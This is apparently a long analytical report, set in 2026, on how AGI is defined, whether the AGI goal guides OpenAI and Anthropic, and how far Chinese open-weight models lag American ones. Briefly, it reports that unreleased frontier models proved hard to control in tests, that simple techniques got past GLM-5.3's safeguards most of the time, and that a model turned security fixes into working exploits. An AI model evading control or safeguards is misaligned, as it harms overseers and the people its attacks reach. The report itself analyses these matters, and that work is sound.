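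The verdicts also depend on what counts as the system. A model's results can change with its harness, the software around it that gives it tools and controls what it sees and remembers. On ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize uses to test whether AI can work out unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one from OpenAI that improved its memory. In May, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

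Hendrycks and colleagues would call OpenAI's harness a "capability contortion", their term for using one strength to hide a weakness, as when long inputs and external search make up for a model's lack of lasting memory. The objection is fair when judging the model's own abilities but weak when judging its ability to do work, since employers let people use notebooks and would not care where an AI keeps its notes. The ten-ability score should therefore probably exclude much of what a harness adds, while the charter's test should include it.

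Even the headline numbers were inconsistent. Forlini reported 66% for the standard harness, the figure Chollet had posted, although ARC Prize's table has 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. The figure for Astra's rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back. These differences are much smaller than the jump from less than 1%, but they would matter if a contract or a law depended on an exact score.

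### Claims that AGI has already arrived

The best-known claim that AGI has been reached came from Sam Altman, who suggested on the Big Technology Podcast in late 2025 that "AGI kinda went whooshing by," according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He thought people should accept that developers had built AGI, that it had not changed the world much yet, and that only some people recognised it. He also regretted that nobody had defined the term.

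He proposed defining superintelligence instead, as a system that could outperform any person, even one with AI help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory. This standard is much higher but no easier to test, because no country can run the same presidency twice to compare the results.

At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. He had once expected a single big moment, but now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces. Some reports presented this as a company announcement, but OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, according to Android Authority.

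A formal declaration of AGI a year earlier could have led to a dispute with Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have reviewed it, and a positive verdict would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, nothing in the published terms depended on a declaration. Brockman therefore risked little by welcoming the AGI era, and his remark is weaker evidence than a declaration that put money at risk.

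Jensen Huang went further on 6 September, posting "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang had made a similar claim before, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*. His company, Nvidia, made the more than 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that 400,000 more were on the way.

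Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* assesses Astra against criteria that the consultancy had already published in August 2025. They require a system to teach itself, collaborate, and build software tools. Forrester found that Astra built its own tools while playing unfamiliar games, learned within a single session but retained nothing afterwards, and was weak at collaboration. It concluded that Astra had reached "competent" AGI, the lowest of Forrester's four stages.

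Writing the criteria first is good practice because it stops a judge from adjusting the standard to fit the result. But Forrester's lowest stage requires only that a system work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision. That is almost the opposite of what OpenAI's charter requires, and a general system surely shouldn't need to stay in one domain. Forrester also sells advice on how to prepare for AGI.

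ARC Prize had perhaps the best reason to celebrate, since Astra had made most of the progress on the ARC-AGI-3 test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact algebraic notation for its notes on the games. Yet ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop thought the evidence was still lacking. ARC Prize's restraint is more persuasive than the AGI claims of people who sell the models or the chips.

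### Forecasts of the date

Forecasts of AGI often look contradictory because forecasters answer different questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a poll it took in April and May on when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

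This milestone is so demanding that AI could beat leading programmers, lawyers and accountants and still miss it because of one other occupation. Competent AGI is a much lower bar, so the same forecaster could believe that it had arrived in 2026 and still answer 2050. Without the condition, anyone who thinks the milestone might not come this century would give a later date. But the respondents answered before Astra's release and before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and some of them would probably give earlier dates now.

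Experts in a different survey that Aguilera Briones cites also gave 2047 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 10% chance by 2027. For the full automation of labour, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is probably due largely to the wording of the questions. This is a good reason not to rely on any single median date.

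Company leaders mostly give earlier dates and looser definitions. According to Todd, Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Todd gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029, and he thinks fully general AI could follow soon afterwards. His forecast about AI research is more useful than a date for AGI alone because people could check it without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

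### What evidence would settle the question

More test results won't produce agreement on what AGI means, because they can't show whether to judge a system by its ability to learn, as Chollet does, or by the work it can do, as OpenAI does in its charter. Aguilera Briones argues that AGI resembles the terms in politics and art that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested, because people who use them are also judging what matters.

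Evidence can settle whether a given system meets a given definition of AGI, but someone must first choose the tasks and their weights and specify which people the system must match, how much time and help each side gets, and whether results achieved with a harness count. Someone other than the developer should then run the test on tasks the developer has not seen. The 2025 expert panel was independent but had no published criterion. The ten-ability score has one, but nobody has been appointed to judge systems against it.

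The tasks also need to last much longer than those in most current tests. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, proposes a step in this direction, a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge sets several days of computer work and compares the AI with a skilled professional.

A stronger version would place AI systems in randomly selected office jobs for several months, with managers who did not know which workers were AI. A system that learned most of these jobs as quickly as new employees do, and then matched the typical professional, would meet the standard for Competent AGI and Liang Wenfeng's test of a new employee. It would also have shown the lasting memory that GPT-5 lost ten points for lacking, and much of the independence that Amodei requires. People could still dispute whether it met the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it would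 not have done physical work and because matching professionals may not be enough. If the system kept forgetting what its colleagues had taught it, its scores on short tests would be a poor reason to call it AGI under any of these definitions except the one based on profit.

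## Does the goal guide what the companies do?

OpenAI and Anthropic could pursue AGI sincerely even if nobody can say exactly when they will have reached it. One hypothesis is that they choose research, products and staff according to what brings AGI closer or makes it safer. A competing hypothesis, close to Belsunces Gonçalves's account of deep hype, is that they are ordinary technology businesses and the goal mainly helps them raise money, attract staff and excuse losses.

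Either kind of company would spend heavily on models and sell access to them, so most of what OpenAI and Anthropic do fits both hypotheses. Their predictions differ in these areas:

| | If the goal steers the company | If the goal mainly raises money |
|---|---|---|
| Research | It funds work with no product in sight, even when money is short | Research stays close to the next product, and long-term work is the first to go |
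| Products | It sells what pays for research or serves the mission | It enters any market that looks profitable |
| Language | Its wording may change, but its plans do not | It talks about AGI when that attracts investors and stops when it doesn't |
| Staff | People join for the mission and leave if the company neglects it | People come and go mainly for pay |
| Safety | It sometimes gives up substantial revenue | It takes precautions only while they are cheap |

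A company could sincerely want to build AGI without caring much how it turns out. Both companies' formal missions are about how AGI turns out, but only the safety row tests whether they care about that.

### Models the companies do not sell

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

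Keeping their best models off the market seems to support the steering hypothesis, because companies that cared only about sales would want to sell their best products. But Mills's sources said that the companies had struggled to make the models safe enough to release, so they may be holding them back reluctantly. Any business would hesitate to sell a model that might break into other companies' computers.

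Unreleased models also have commercial value because they can help to build the next product. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell. Its staff used Model 2 and another model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called such models part of its standard research and development.

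Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. The companies could still sell business, science and mathematics products that rely on those models. If one company withheld its models while its competitors kept selling direct access, that would be much stronger evidence that the goal guides its decisions than the current delays are. Some employees told Mills that they expect executives to choose profits over safety. They know the companies well, but they were predicting decisions that executives had not yet made. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us".

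### Research spending

In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models and had $4.5 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. It lost about $5.2 billion, and would have lost about $1.1 billion without the training costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion that year and had $13 billion in revenue, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

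Much of this money does not go directly into products. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, took only a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments because they have many plausible ideas and can't tell in advance which will work.

But a company with no interest in AGI would also have to spend heavily on research to stay in this market. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic had stopped training new models in 2025 to cut its losses, it would soon have had little that customers wanted to buy.

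Automated AI research looks more like a pursuit of AGI, since its first user is the company that develops it. Yet it is also Anthropic's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a review of the company's share prospectus, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Seeing which research the companies keep when money is short would separate the hypotheses, but neither company has run short yet.

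### People who join and leave

A mission can attract staff whether or not executives believe in it, so both hypotheses predict that it will. Jacob Coxon both joined Anthropic and left it over safety. Others had already left the industry over its risks. In February 2026, Axios (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were going public with their fears and that some were quitting in protest. These departures show that some employees take the mission seriously enough to leave over it. They are weaker evidence about executives, and to the extent that the protesters are right, they suggest that executives are not following the mission.

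Fortune (2026) covered Coxon's resignation and quoted another insider, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He thought the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic itself gives the second reason for being at the frontier, so if he is right, both hypotheses are partly right.

The decision to stay is harder to interpret. Anthropic's November listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, and its seven founders together held about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing for about $1.9 billion and kept almost all of their stake. That shows confidence in the company, but they could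 be confident about its mission, its share price or both.

### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's purpose

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's main early funders, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning the charity into a business that enriched them. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and order a payment of up to $134 billion or $150 billion, depending on the news report.

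OpenAI could defend itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit without denying that it had been founded to benefit humanity. Its lawyers argued that Musk's donations had come with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They said Musk himself had proposed a for-profit structure if he could keep control, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the lawyers also presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm with major investors to build large language models.

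The 2018 evidence is the most relevant to the two hypotheses. ChatGPT was still four years away, so OpenAI had no popular product to profit from, but its founders already thought their goal required investors' money. This suggests that the business began as a way to pay for the research, though it doesn't show that it still is.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours, deciding only that he had sued too late. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, the time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, saying that substantial evidence supported it, and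 dismissed the claims.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still unresolved after the verdict. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk owns a competing company, so his motives are as open to question as OpenAI's.

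### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Altman had earlier called the idea disturbing and said OpenAI would use advertising only as a last resort, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*, a Bulgarian report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Advertising has little to do with building AGI, so the decision seems to support the second hypothesis.

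OpenAI can also defend advertising as part of the mission. In early 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of them consumer subscribers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Well over nine in ten users paid nothing, and advertising is one way to keep serving them. Under Altman's 2026 principles, which aim for the widest possible use, almost any popular product serves the stated goal. This makes it harder to test whether the goal guides what OpenAI does, because the company could count a product as a success for the mission even if it distracted from research.

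Advertising has brought OpenAI little money so far. In August, the advertising business was on course for about $1 billion a year, or about 2% of the company's total revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year by October. That is far too little to decide whether OpenAI can afford its research. Brockman said in the autumn that businesses now provide most of the company's revenue. OpenAI sold ads even though Altman disliked them and they earned so little, which suggests that it pays attention to ordinary commercial opportunities. By contrast, Liang Wenfeng chose not to spend heavily on keeping DeepSeek's chatbot users.

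### The retreat from the word

In late 2025, industry leaders began to distance themselves from the term AGI. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collected examples. Altman had said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", and Daniela Amodei later called it "outdated". Satya Nadella doubted that anyone would soon achieve AGI as defined in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, called the idea marketing "hypnosis".

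Gizmodo argued that companies were dropping the promise of AGI because language models cannot reach it. This would fit the second hypothesis well, but later events count against it. Models became much more capable during 2026, and in September Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". If executives had quietly concluded that AGI was out of reach, they would have had little reason to return to the word.

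The people Gizmodo quotes also had different reasons for disliking the term. Dario Amodei had rejected it in 2024, well before the retreat. The AGI clause gave Nadella a financial reason to say that AGI was far away. Altman's OpenAI started to talk about an automated researcher instead, and its spending on research kept growing. The new target was more specific than AGI, while a company backing away from a promise would be expected to choose a vaguer one.

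### What investors paid for

Companies with AGI as their goal have raised very large sums. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Mowshowitz puts the total Anthropic raised before its listing at $141 billion. The listing and related private share sales brought in more than $107 billion on top of that, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

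OpenAI has more need than Anthropic to excuse its losses with the goal of AGI. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It expects to spend $278 billion more than it earns between 2026 and 2030, with computing costs of $856 billion against revenue of $840 billion. It told investors that annual revenue would rise from $36 billion to $350 billion over the same period. Investors are therefore betting on roughly tenfold growth, but they can do so without believing in AGI.

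Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but made a profit on its own adjusted measure. By Mowshowitz's count, it still had $131 billion of the money it had raised, so it had spent little of it. But Yeni Şafak puts its commitments to rent chips and servers, which it has to pay whatever happens to its sales, at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026.

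If the mission were mainly a way to raise money, Anthropic should have emphasized it when selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does give the company's purpose on the cover, and the Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that nearly a third of the filing covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That suggests executives saw the mission as a possible worry for shareholders as well as an attraction. It is also discouraging for anyone who hopes that the mission will prevail over shareholders' interests.

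Investors' doubts in the autumn were mostly about revenue. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%, and after a company briefing in October, prospective buyers cut their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion to $1.4–1.5 trillion. They lowered their estimates again after AI shares fell sharply on 5 November. If investors had been betting only on AGI, one slower quarter would not have mattered so much. Demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to price its shares at $83, above its planned range. The price rose 17% on the first day, but by 24 November the shares were trading below $83 before the market opened, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

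OpenAI postponed its own stock market listing, citing public concern about the risks of AI. Some experts think it was also worried about how the market would value a company with such large losses. Either concern would have been a reason to wait, so the delay is weak evidence of which one guided the company.

### Choices that would separate the hypotheses

Both the goal and revenue can guide a company's decisions, because selling models pays for the research and compute that produce better models, which then bring in more revenue. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points to an apparent contradiction, but a company that believed it had to stay at the frontier to make AI safe would behave in the same way. Choices in which the goal and revenue conflict are better evidence of which one guides a company.

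There have been a few small conflicts. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. It then released the model but at first limited the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI lost some sales for a few weeks, but a release that led to a serious attack could have cost it much more. Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. It also updated its models in response to customers' complaints, including that they refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The companies' training pauses later in the year cost more but also lasted only weeks.

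A harder test would be a delay long enough to make a company miss a revenue target, especially if a rival was already selling a similar model. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that boards plan for this by working out what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, its customers and its executives' pay. It also recommends that companies specify in advance who can order a pause, what has to change before work restarts, and who can overrule the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If a risk report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

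Ordinary shareholders could not vote down such a delay. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote through a single special share, and the trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic would therefore struggle to blame its shareholders if it put revenue first. The same structure makes it hard for outsiders to enforce the mission. Sharma notes that to sue over the trust agreement, shareholders must hold at least 10% of a class of voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the case.

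Another test will come if money runs short. OpenAI's financial model shows that the money it raised in March could run out in 2028, the year it hopes to have an automated researcher. The second hypothesis would seem much more likely if OpenAI then cut long-term research to protect ChatGPT and its advertising, and the first would if it kept the research going and sold less.

Companies could provide some evidence now of whether the goal guides them by publishing how they divide compute between safety research, other research and customers. OpenAI could provide clearer evidence if a safety-minded rival came close to AGI first. Its charter promises to stop competing with such a rival and help it, and keeping that promise would be very hard to explain as a way of raising money.

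## How far behind the Chinese developers are

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that nears AGI first can work only if people can tell how close the rival is. The usual measure for Chinese developers is the capability gap, the time between a leading model reaching a given test score and a rival's model matching it. Published estimates range from about two to ten months, partly because analysts use different tests and count from different dates.

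### Working out a gap in months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September, so Kimi was about three months behind. As a formula:

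gap(t) = t − (first day s on which F(s) ≥ R(t))

Here t is the day of the comparison, R(t) is the best score any rival model has reached by day t, and F(s) is the best score among the closed models the public could use on day s.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the day from which it is counted. Kimi's gap was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot launched the model, 64 days on 4 November, when it published the weights, and 93 days on 3 December, although its score had not changed. The gap grows by a day every day until a rival releases something better, so a figure from release day makes the follower look closer than a later one would.

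Averages over a longer period avoid this problem. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That equals 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Their organisation, Epoch AI, had estimated a three-month lag in October 2025.

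The gap has not been shrinking steadily. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at its widest, 9.8 months, around the release of DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024. But DeepSeek's R1, released soon afterwards, was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about open models. Using METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models complete with 50% success, it estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It also finds that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted curves are thin support for that projection, especially since Anthropic's progress has sped up. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described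 the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much a rival has to improve to catch up. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi, and Moonshot might need more or less than three months to reach that score. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the gap was shorter than before but "the months are denser now". If Anthropic is improving twice as fast as it was, as METR estimated, a three-month gap in late 2026 represents about as much progress as a six-month gap did in 2025.

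### Why the gap is longer in cybersecurity

Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI applied the same method to cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. When they published on 16 October, the best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier, in March or April 2026 if counted back from the publication date.

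Raschka and Epoch AI thus measured different models on different subjects, seven weeks apart. Moonshot had not yet launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in mid-October, and including it might not have shortened the cybersecurity gap anyway. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse, so Kimi's weakness at hacking is partly deliberate. Moonshot's own test results, which ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces, show how uneven the model is:

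| Test (higher is better) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| OSWorld V2.1 (operating a computer) | 79.6 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | 39.4 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 60.9 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software flaws) | 74.7 | 83.0 | 100 | 91.0 |
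| ExploitGym (attacking software flaws) | 20.7 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 34.5 |

Kimi matched the best American models on command-line work but scored half as much as Astra on ExploitGym. An index that averages many tests hides such differences.

Even within cybersecurity, the gap depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Decoder reported that the lag was about four months on narrow tasks and about seven on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months outside cybersecurity, on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

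A six-month lag gives software companies time to prepare, but a model six months behind can still be dangerous. Selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models became widely available. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

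### Why the true gap is probably longer

Developers know the questions in public tests and can train for them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. That is a good reason to distrust small gaps on well-known benchmarks.

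Results from everyday use also suggest a longer gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which is based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave AI agents real tasks. thezvi thought Kimi K3 was probably better at benchmarks than at practical work, partly because Moonshot tested it at maximum effort, using many more tokens than American models typically need. He estimated it was at least four months behind, and more likely six.

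Unreleased models add to the gap. Raschka measures from the date a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for two months before its release, for example, Kimi would have been five months behind it on 3 December. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's chart of its pretraining results included an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, its best public model. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so the correction is the American release delay minus the Chinese one. Nobody outside the companies knows either delay, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within two weeks of launching it, while many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their best models are too dangerous to release.

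Raschka's comparison may overstate China's lag because it leaves out Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in November without releasing its weights. He compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States only because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Qwen4-Max is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China is less than three months behind on released models.

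A business choosing a model should look at the gap between the models it can buy, but the gap between developers' private models matters more for who will build AGI first, because developers use those models to build their successors.

### Chips and money

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly. The restrictions have made compute more expensive and harder for Chinese developers to get, but have not cut them off. Zhipu began adapting its GLM-5 models to Chinese chips in February 2026, after the US tightened access to Nvidia's best products. Zhipu's technical lead would not say which chips it trained the models on. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng telling investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably ones barred by the US rules. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned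 Nvidia chips, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

Liang, who sees compute as the main American advantage, also told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. By contrast, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Liang said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese alternative to Nvidia, and was cautiously optimistic about training models on its chips. Investors asked about this more than anything else, and with reason. Programmers have spent years writing AI software for Nvidia's system, CUDA, and Liang's case assumes that Nvidia's advantage from this will shrink.

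TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. That would be ten times Huawei's earlier allocation and one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. But DeepSeek intends to use them for inference (running finished models for users) and has no current plans to train on them. They could still help its research by freeing Nvidia chips for training.

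The Inner Mongolia data centre will not close the gap soon. It might begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, depending on how many chips Huawei can make, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

Larger Chinese companies are further along. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre that is already operating in the same city, Ulanqab, and that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, may be using. Epoch AI estimates that the centre's Huawei chips have as much computing power as 123,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model that analysts use as a unit, and that this could rise to 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. DeepSeek's shortage therefore doesn't show how much computing power China has in total.

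There is a similar gap in funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised several times as much as DeepSeek. Moonshot had raised about $2 billion when Blaze Media published *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). China also supports its developers through a state fund of about $8 billion, which is small by comparison. However, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI out of their existing businesses, and funding rounds don't include that money.

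Chinese developers have stayed within months of companies with far more money and chips. This suggests that they use compute more efficiently, that following takes fewer resources than leading, or probably both. A follower knows that a result is possible before spending anything on it, and can learn from the leader's models and published methods.

### Training data and distillation

Developers need examples of good work as well as text from the internet, and American companies started collecting them earlier. These companies may also have a growing advantage in feedback from users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on users' reactions. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see where people correct it or give up, but it can't see this when other businesses run an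 open-weight model on their machines. DeepSeek may therefore be missing useful training data because it releases its models openly and neglects its chatbot.

Distillation is one way to make up for this. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can replace expensive work by human experts, since the stronger model has already learned from them. Businesses often legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

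In late July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House intensified its accusations of illicit distillation and suggested that it might impose sanctions or bar American companies from using Chinese models. It accused Moonshot of training on an Anthropic model's answers. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights.

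thezvi thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, and probably Fable in particular, but that this was nothing close to the whole explanation for Kimi K3's success. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model so far, and a larger model would be expected to perform better. Its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That counts against the idea that a sudden burst of copying produced K3, though it would fit a steady amount of distillation over several generations.

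Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.1 by almost eight points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which it could hardly have done by copying Fable's answers alone. Moonshot says it trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, which would better explain the result. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers time and labour, but it probably doesn't account for most of what their models can do.

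Relying on distillation also gives Chinese developers a reason to worry about unreleased models. They can't distill a model they can't use, so if American companies keep their best systems private, Chinese developers will have to do more of the work themselves. The gap could then widen even if Chinese research continued at the same speed.

American businesses resisted the threatened ban. Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by that weekend. Google and OpenAI, which like Anthropic had not signed at first, joined a day later. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Since 16 October, China has required companies to register exports of certain AI technologies, including open-weight models, though the rule does not apply to weights that were already public.

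### What cheap models do to prices

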